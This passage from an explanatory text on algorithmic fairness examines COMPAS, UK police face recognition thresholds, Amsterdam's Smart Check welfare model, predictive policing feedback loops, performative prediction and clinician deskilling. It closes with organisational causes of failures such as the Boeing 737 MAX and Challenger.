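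The clinics were not randomly assigned, and several of the researchers work for the company that provides the care, so the size of that effect needs confirming. Still, the reasoning also applies to the repaired score, because illness, though a better proxy than cost, is an imperfect measure of how much a patient would benefit.

### The same score for groups with different base rates

A system with a better target can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of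 Black and White defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together, using this identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is a group's base rate of reoffending, and FPR is the score's false positive rate for that group. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who are not rated high-risk. The identity is the formula for the share of a fraud detector's flags that are correct, solved for the false positive rate.

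Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each differ only in their reoffending rates. In both groups, 60% of a risk score's high-risk ratings are right, and the score misses 35% of reoffenders.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 325 | 195 |
| Others with a high-risk rating | 217 of 500 | 130 of 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

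The group with the higher reoffending rate has more correct high-risk ratings, and therefore more wrong ones. Those wrong ratings are also spread over fewer people, because a smaller share of the group doesn't reoffend. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

This proves that an imperfect score can't have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in two groups with different base rates. The same arithmetic applies to a human judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk, so somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that equalising false positive rates in the Florida data while keeping ratings equally reliable would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. In at least some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let a high-risk rating be less reliable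 for one group than the other, for example by using different cut-offs. Many people would object to holding defendants of different races to different standards, but no option can satisfy everyone.

Recorded base rates of reoffending may be wrong because they include only the offences that come to light. According to the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group's base rate will look higher than it is, and the error can grow when police use the data to decide where to patrol.

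It also doesn't prove that the gap must be large. If 90% of high-risk ratings were right in the example above, the false positive rates would be 7% and 3%, so the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to 4. Better prediction wouldn't make the rates equal, but the difference would harm far fewer people.

The harm from a wrong high-risk rating depends partly on what the rating is used for. Suppose a high-risk rating adds twelve months to a sentence, and the false positive rate is 43% for the group with the higher base rate of reoffending and 19% for the other group. People who would not have reoffended then serve about three months longer on average if they belong to the first group. If the rating instead gets people into a programme that helps them avoid reoffending, as it does in some US courts, the same errors give that group more help. So this harm comes mostly from how the rating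 is used, although a more accurate model would reduce it.

### Where police set the threshold

A court that uses a risk score has to decide which scores count as "high risk". UK police had to make a similar decision about face recognition, and their choice made a known bias worse.

Officers use the Police National Database to identify people in pictures from sources such as CCTV or doorbell cameras. Software from Cognitec compares each picture with about 19 million photographs of people in custody and scores each comparison for similarity. It then returns the highest-scoring matches above a threshold. Lowering the threshold returns more correct matches, but also more photographs of the wrong people.

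The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). A false match occurs when a search for somebody who isn't in the database returns at least one person above the threshold.

| Person in the picture | False matches at a threshold of 0.8 | Correct matches at a threshold of 0.9 |
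|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

The averages hide an even larger difference. At 0.8, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no false matches for anyone, but a smaller disparity in correct matches remained, with the software most likely to miss Black people.

A false match hurts the person whose custody photograph comes up, who may then have to answer police questions. If police arrest members of one group more often, more of that group will be in the database and exposed to this risk, whatever the software's error rates are.

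*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the change a month later after forces complained that the system was giving them fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and internal documents described "a once effective tactic" that now gave results of limited benefit. The authorities have refused to say what threshold police use now.

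The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a figure of about 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, a fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches that return a possible match would mean about 10,500 fewer such searches each month. The figures don't show how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 still found 92% of the people who were in the database, but that test used fairly good photographs, and correct matches may score lower when the picture is a blurry CCTV still. The police may have lost thousands of useful leads, or mostly the names of people who had nothing to do with the crime. To judge whether the reversal was justified, they would need to know how many of the lost leads had been helping to solve cases.

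The Home Office says existing safeguards protect people from the bias. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks the match, and both must treat it as intelligence and look for other evidence. Police reissued this guidance after the laboratory's findings. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not previously heard about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

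The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones, for every group, across a range of thresholds. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a lower threshold, the false match rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for people over 41. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found the correct match for 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

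The harm from the Cognitec software therefore came from both the model and its use. Police could have reduced it by keeping the higher threshold, and the Idemia results suggest that with a better model they might have lost little by doing so. Cognitec itself had newer versions, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes years of improvement in the company's algorithms since the one the police were using.

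The Home Office planned to start testing the Idemia algorithm in police work in early 2026, and expected the police inspectorate to begin an inspection by the end of March. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that group differences persisted across the industry in NIST's September results. In the UK, a 2026 laboratory test of software for live cameras, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, assessed fairness at three thresholds. This is sensible, because a finding that face recognition software is fair applies only to the settings at which it was tested.

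### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An algorithm that the Dutch government used to look for childcare benefit fraud contributed to a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use such technology responsibly, and it tried hard to build a fair system.

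Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that a model called Smart Check would flag fewer applications and find more of those with serious errors. It shared several versions of the model and its test results with journalists from three news organisations, whose account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

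The developers trained the model on the outcomes of 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. There are many competing definitions of fairness, and the city chose one under which wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups.

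The first model failed this test badly in May 2022. The developers then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which applicants with a non-Western nationality had made significant errors, and more weight to such cases involving applicants with a Western nationality. This fixed the imbalance between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city decided to try it on real applications in 2023, with caseworkers reviewing the same ones.

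| | Who got more of the wrong flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model | Non-Western nationals (nearly twice the rate of Western nationals) and men (14% more) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model was biased in the opposite direction from the first version. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag parents than other applicants, a bias the city had not checked for. The model flagged more applications for investigation, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing which ones to investigate.

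The journalists' account doesn't establish why the bias changed direction. One plausible reason is that the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered ordinary applicants. Reweighting could balance the errors among the people chosen for investigation without balancing them among ordinary applicants. Chance may also have contributed, since 1,600 applications don't produce many wrong flags to compare between groups. The first model's bias was clearly in the model and its data. The later bias appeared only when the city used the reweighted model on new applicants, so repeating the earlier test would not have revealed it.

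Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly. Checking every combination of sex, nationality and neighbourhood soon becomes impractical. The British face recognition results show the danger of relying on averages, because the false match rate for Black people as a whole did not reveal that nearly all the errors involved women.

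In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Some of the project's staff wanted another year to improve the algorithm. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers who were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. That is a fair question, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias. But even compared with the caseworkers, the model put the extra burden on the same groups, flagged too many people and was no better at finding errors. The case for continuing would have been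 much stronger if the model had been as accurate in the pilot as in earlier tests.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register, lists the system as out of use. But it still states that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and chooses cases better than staff do. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, more than a year after the pilot's results had contradicted those claims.

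Some critics objected to the purpose of the system more than to its errors. A council representing benefit recipients argued that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, perhaps with the same bias, but a wrong flag would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

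### Why a fair system may not stay fair

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a system designed for one social setting will work properly in another. Computer scientists value reusable code, and the same learning method can sort loan applicants, job candidates or defendants. Fairness is harder to transfer because it depends on assumptions about what the data measure, how groups differ and which mistakes do the most harm.

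For example, a company that screens job applications may not mind letting a few weak candidates through, since it will interview them anyway. A court deciding who should wait in jail for trial may care most about people whom the score wrongly labels dangerous. If a developer made the screening tool fair by equalising one kind of error, the court might need the other kind equalised instead. Selbst and colleagues say that even two courts may differ too much for a system to be moved safely from one to the other. In Amsterdam, the system stayed in the same city and handled the same kind of benefit, but it was no longer fair when it moved from old files to new applicants.

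Engineers have methods for adapting a model to new data, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these methods are too narrow because they treat a new setting only as a change in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. For example, an insurer might use the American hospital score to forecast spending, and a hospital might then use it to choose patients for extra care. The patients, data and predictions can all stay the same, but the change in decision is enough to make the score unfair, and statistical monitoring of the inputs would not detect it.

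Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as criminal justice, so calling a piece of technology fair on its own is a category error. That may be right about the word "fair", but it can make improvements to models sound less useful than they are. The new target for the hospital score reduced the measured bias by 84% in a national dataset, so the benefit extended beyond the hospital where researchers found the problem. A face recognition algorithm with hardly any false matches for anyone would also leave much less room for unfairness, whichever police force used it.

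### What people do with a biased recommendation

The organisations in these cases all relied on people to catch the software's mistakes. Optum pointed to doctors' expertise, the Home Office to its trained operators, and Amsterdam to the several employees who would examine an application before refusing it. Selbst and colleagues warn that a fairness guarantee can fail when people act on the software's output. Judges who receive risk scores may follow them too readily, ignore them, or depart from them more often for one group than another, so a developer who has tested only the scores can't know how fair the final decisions will be.

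The hospital study gives some direct evidence of how much doctors corrected the score's bias. Doctors could consider patients' records as well as the score, and 19.2% of the patients who ended up in the programme were Black. If the hospital had instead picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, at the rates it actually enrolled them, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from among those with similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The data could therefore have been used to correct much of the bias, but the doctors' decisions corrected little or none of it.

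This does not prove that the doctors copied the score. Obermeyer and colleagues compared real decisions with simulated ones that left out practical matters that also affect who joins a programme. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers biased or unbiased recommendations for the same cases and compare their decisions.

Even careful reviewers may leave a disparity in place. Suppose police operators reject 95% of false matches in every group. At the 0.8 threshold, the false match rate would fall from 9.9% to about 0.5% for Black women and from 0.04% to 0.002% for White people. Far fewer people would be harmed, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. To remove the disparity, operators would have to catch a larger share of the false matches in groups for which the software makes more of them. The National Physical Laboratory excluded the operators' work from its tests, so its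 results don't show whether they do.

Reviewers can also fail to check a system's output. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes wrongful arrests in the American city to police who treated the software's suggestions as sufficient grounds for arrest instead of investigating further. The harm came from how police used the software, since even a much better model will sometimes suggest the wrong person. British guidance forbids arresting someone on the software's suggestion alone, and by November 2025 UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database. It is unknown how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee the forces, said the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design", in a statement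 reported in Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*.

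## How do AI systems change the people and data they depend on?

An AI system in use can change both its data and the skill of the people checking its output, though in most of the examples so far these stay the same. For example, police records depend partly on where software sent patrols last month, and a doctor who has worked with AI for a year may have become worse at working without it. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs change the world or the data that later shape its outputs. Feedback loops can shrink errors or make them grow, so finding one isn't enough to tell whether a system is dangerous.

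### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so police can send patrols there. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the first and 40 in the second. Suppose also that patrols always go to the district with more records, and police record only the crimes that patrols find. After 100 more records, the count is 160 to 40. The first district's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%, although both districts still have the same amount of crime. The software would also look accurate, because every new record came from the district it had picked.

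Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used illegal drugs by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police's drug crime records for each day of 2011. If police had followed its predictions, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although both groups used drugs at similar estimated rates.

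According to The Markup (2021), PredPol usually replied to critics that its algorithm used no data about race. But in Oakland, the locations of past arrests would have given the algorithm much of the same information.

So far the software has only copied an existing imbalance. To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added these extra crimes to the records. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere. No Oakland patrols had followed these predictions, so the study shows what the algorithm would do with such data, but not how real officers would respond to its predictions.

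### A model with an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically when such a loop runs away. They imagined an urn with a red ball for every recorded crime in one district and a black ball for every recorded crime in another. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. This rule is milder than the one in the first example because the district with fewer records still gets some patrols.

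If crime is equal in the two districts, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start. With 60 red and 40 black, it will usually end up between 50% and 70%. The feedback loop doesn't push the share all the way to one colour, but it doesn't reliably bring it to 50% either, which is the share that would match the equal crime rates.

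If crime rates differ even slightly, the loop does run away, though this can take a very long time. When a visit has a 10% chance of turning up a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. But its records would have to grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of its records to the first district's to double. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland with a larger difference in drug use, letting old records gradually expire. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending every patrol to the area with more drug use, which had only 57% of the crime.

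Police also record crimes that residents report, regardless of where officers patrol. Including these reports helps a great deal in the urn model. If they count equally with crimes that patrols find, the same Oakland figures give the busier area about 60% of the patrols, close to the 57% that would match its share of crime. PredPol's algorithm did less well in simulation, where it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

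Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require changing the software. Suppose 90% of patrols go to one of two districts with equal crime. Of every 100 crimes that police find, about 90 will be in that district and 10 in the other. The police discard 90% of the first group and 10% of the second before updating the records, which leaves nine crimes from each. The more often patrols visit a district, the larger the share of crimes found there that the police discard. Crimes that residents report stay in the records, because they don't depend on the patrols.

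In simulations, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm then stayed close to the true crime rates, although PredPol's results remained noisy. But the correction needs at least a few patrols in every district. In the first example, where all patrols go to one place, it would discard every new record and leave the count at 60 to 40. Ensign and colleagues tested only two districts at a time and assumed that officers find crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. The correction may not work if officers search people more aggressively in one district, or if residents of another don't trust the police enough to call them.

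### Evidence from real cities

Drug offences are close to a worst case for feedback because police mostly find them by looking for them, whereas burglary victims usually report the crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in Los Angeles that used reported burglaries and car thefts. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 small target areas. Each day, either an algorithm or a human analyst was randomly assigned to choose the areas, and the officers didn't know which.

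The ethnic mix of the people arrested was about the same whether or not the algorithm chose the target areas. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower.

The trial is better evidence of what officers did than a simulation, but it didn't test for a slow feedback loop. The maps alternated between the two methods, so if patrols were gradually distorting the records, the distortion could have affected both. The trial didn't establish whether arrests on the analysts' days were fair to begin with, or count stops and searches. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm. They and Valasik warned that pessimism might be justified if police applied the method to arrests or to crimes where officers have more discretion.

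Most police forces that stop using the software will still use maps of recent crime. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's algorithm with this older method over 300 simulated days, using real crime records from Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five of eight settings and was the most accurate in seven. They conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run, although by one of their measures the gap grew fastest when police used only the past month's crimes. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

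Missing records can also leave people with too little protection. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their actual crime rate. In *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) deleted records from Chicago communities dominated by one ethnic group. The model then generally missed more crime affecting that group, though Asian-majority communities were an exception. If residents of a neglected area stop calling the police because nobody comes, its records could shrink further, creating another feedback loop, this time towards under-policing.

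Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz and Oakland have banned predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. But the UK plans to use AI to predict crime and allocate police before 2030, according to Jiang and colleagues, who also cite a randomised trial in Montevideo in which such a system did not significantly reduce crime compared with local analysts. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) describes how the US Border Patrol uses AI to flag drivers whose movements look suspicious. If the agency retrained the system on the results of stopping these drivers, it would have little information about drivers the system had never flagged. Amsterdam had a similar gap in its data when it trained Smart Check only on people it had already chosen to investigate.

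### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of this problem. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D, which describes how common each combination of applicant and outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results once people act on that particular model. A model's **performative risk** is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

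PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's prediction is for one case. The parameters θ appear twice because changing them changes both the model's predictions and the cases it will be used on.

A model is **stable** if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is **optimal** if its performative risk is the lowest that any model could achieve, allowing for how each would change the data. The stable and optimal models can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues illustrate with a biased coin.

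The same arithmetic applies to a bank with two equally large groups of applicants. Suppose that without any predictions 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group would default. For every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, interest rates push the real default rate 2 points in the same direction. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% for the riskier group, and 74% then default. The bank retrains the model to predict 74%, and 74.8% default. After a few more rounds the model predicts 75%, and 75% default.

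| Model | Predicted default, riskier group | Actual default, riskier group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the risk. This pushes more of the riskier group into default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict and reduces the model's error by more than the exaggeration adds. The model is optimal only in having the smallest error, and the bank and its customers may be no better off. The stable model would pass any check that compared its predictions with what happened, even though those predictions cause five of every 75 defaults in the riskier group.

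Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, for suitably well-behaved loss functions, when

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The number γ describes how sharply the average error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. If γ is large, a small shift in the data can't move the best fit far. The number β limits how much a change in the data or the model can alter the direction and size of training adjustments.

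Together these limit how much each retraining can change the model to at most εβ/γ times the previous change. If that factor is 0.5, a change of 8 units is followed by a change of at most 4, then 2, then 1, and the model approaches a single stable point. In the bank example, each change was a fifth of the one before. If the factor is 1 or more, the changes may never die out. Suppose a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers fill it. The retrained app predicts a jam, so drivers stay away, and the next version predicts a clear road again. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which retraining flips between two predictions forever.

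The condition is hard to check because organisations rarely know how their data would respond to a different model. If it fails, retraining is no longer guaranteed to work, but it may still work. Researchers have since extended the theory. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports that retraining a generative model partly on its own output converges if that output is a small enough share of the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies ideas about stability to retraining language models.

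A stable model can still be badly wrong. If a model sends every patrol to one of two districts with equal crime, it remains stable because all the new crime records come from that district. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when people deploy it. That assumption fits a bank better than police records that accumulate over years or a doctor whose skills slowly fade.

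### Skill and attention

Many AI safeguards rely on a person to check the system's output and take over if it fails. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI developers for shifting the job of noticing and controlling risk onto operators and users. This is worrying partly because working with a reliable machine may make people worse at that job.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about people who supervise automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask people to watch the machine and step in when it can't do the task. But operators who rarely do the task by hand lose practice, and they have to take over in unusual situations, when the task is hardest. Bainbridge also cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't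 reliably watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. The most successful automation may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge's argument covers two effects. Automation complacency is a loss of attention while the machine is working, as when the pharmacists began to skim a more accurate model's answers. An on-screen warning might restore that attention. Skill loss means doing the task worse when the machine is absent, and a warning can't fix that.

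The best-known recent evidence of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

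*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk suspected that over-reliance on AI was the cause, according to Fortune (2025).

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors or centres to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions differences between the patients, seasonal variation and trends that were already under way. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have changed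 how they looked at the screen, which would be easier to reverse.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

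| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones, who may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

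The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian trial had few experienced doctors, and its margin of error still allows for a fall of about five percentage points in their detection rate. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a hospital that keeps its AI and needs staff who can manage when it fails, because its doctors are in the same position as the Polish ones.

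Other evidence is thin. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving with experience anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI performed better later. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of skill loss in clinicians and found only the Polish study. Skill loss is therefore a plausible risk, but one worrying result is not enough to assume that all doctors who use AI will get worse.

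### When loops correct themselves

Acting on a prediction can reduce what was predicted. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by an average of 7.4% at typical levels of patrolling when officers used the algorithm's maps, though the estimate was imprecise. If patrols prevent more crimes than they uncover, recorded crime in an area falls and the software starts sending officers elsewhere. This is more likely with burglary than with drug use, which is one reason the results from Oakland may not apply to software that predicts burglaries. But such a correction can go too far, as with the traffic app.

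When an AI system's outputs shape the data later used to train it, correcting its errors requires information that doesn't depend on those outputs. Residents' reports partly serve this purpose in policing. A police force could also send a small share of its patrols to places chosen at random, and a welfare office could investigate a few random applications. Both would spend some effort on cases that look unpromising, and investigating innocent people burdens them, but without such a sample the organisation can't find out what its system is missing.

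A growing gap between crime records and an independent measure of crime is much better evidence of a runaway loop than rising concentration in the records alone, which may only mean that crime is moving into the area. In the two-district example, repeated victim surveys would keep showing an even split while the first district's share of recorded crime climbed from 60% to 80%. High accuracy on new records is only weak evidence against a runaway loop. Analysts can also check whether each retraining changes the model less than the last, or rerun the system from different starting records. If patrols end up wherever the starting records showed the most crime, the result reflects those records more than actual crime. Semsar and colleagues note that few studies have examined how bias develops over time in real deployments, so most of the evidence for runaway loops in policing comes from simulations.

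The equivalent for people is to measure their performance with and without AI over several years and compare it with that of similar staff who never started using AI. Attention can be tested more easily by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The planted errors also give staff practice, so the test may slow the decline it is meant to detect.

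## How do competition and organisational habits turn into technical failures?

Many faults in AI systems start with decisions that seem non-technical, such as when to release a system, how much to spend on it, and who can delay its launch. These decisions affect which faults engineers build in, which ones testers miss and which ones managers release anyway.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of competition contributing to a technical failure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the aircraft's faults to a commercial decision. After Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. If regulators accepted the result as a variant of the old 737, airlines could also avoid costly simulator training. But the new engines were larger and changed how the aircraft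 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, MCAS responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing down the noses of two aircraft, and both crashed.

Boeing assessed each change to MCAS and found it acceptable. Its employees also did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

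### Lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues describe six habits that contributed to disasters in other industries and that they also see in AI development.

The first is poor risk perception. Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the small probabilities that individual components will fail, which assumes the failures are unrelated. By this method, two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses should fail together only once in a million. But if the same cut to the maintenance budget causes half of each safeguard's failures, they fail together about once in 2,000 uses. Kroll and colleagues give an AI example, the American hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness. Its developers were worried about bias but did not realise that their choice of target would cause it.

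Incentives and constant rush can also lead to technical failures. When a project runs late, people often make up time by reducing safety margins. Before the Chernobyl disaster, operators postponed a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories had enough power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. This left the reactor in a hazardous state that the late shift did not recognise. Kroll and colleagues see similar pressure in talk of an "AI race" and in companies that reward staff for releases and growth but don't let safety reviewers veto a launch.

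Organisations may also suppress bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

The fifth habit is relying on components being safe individually, although safety depends on how they work together. Boeing told regulators that the new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about.

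Organisations often pass the blame for failures to operators. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a cyclist it had failed to recognise. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, though the driver's job was to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Blaming the driver also makes people less likely to fix the system, so the same failure can happen again with a different driver.

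### The Challenger launch

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

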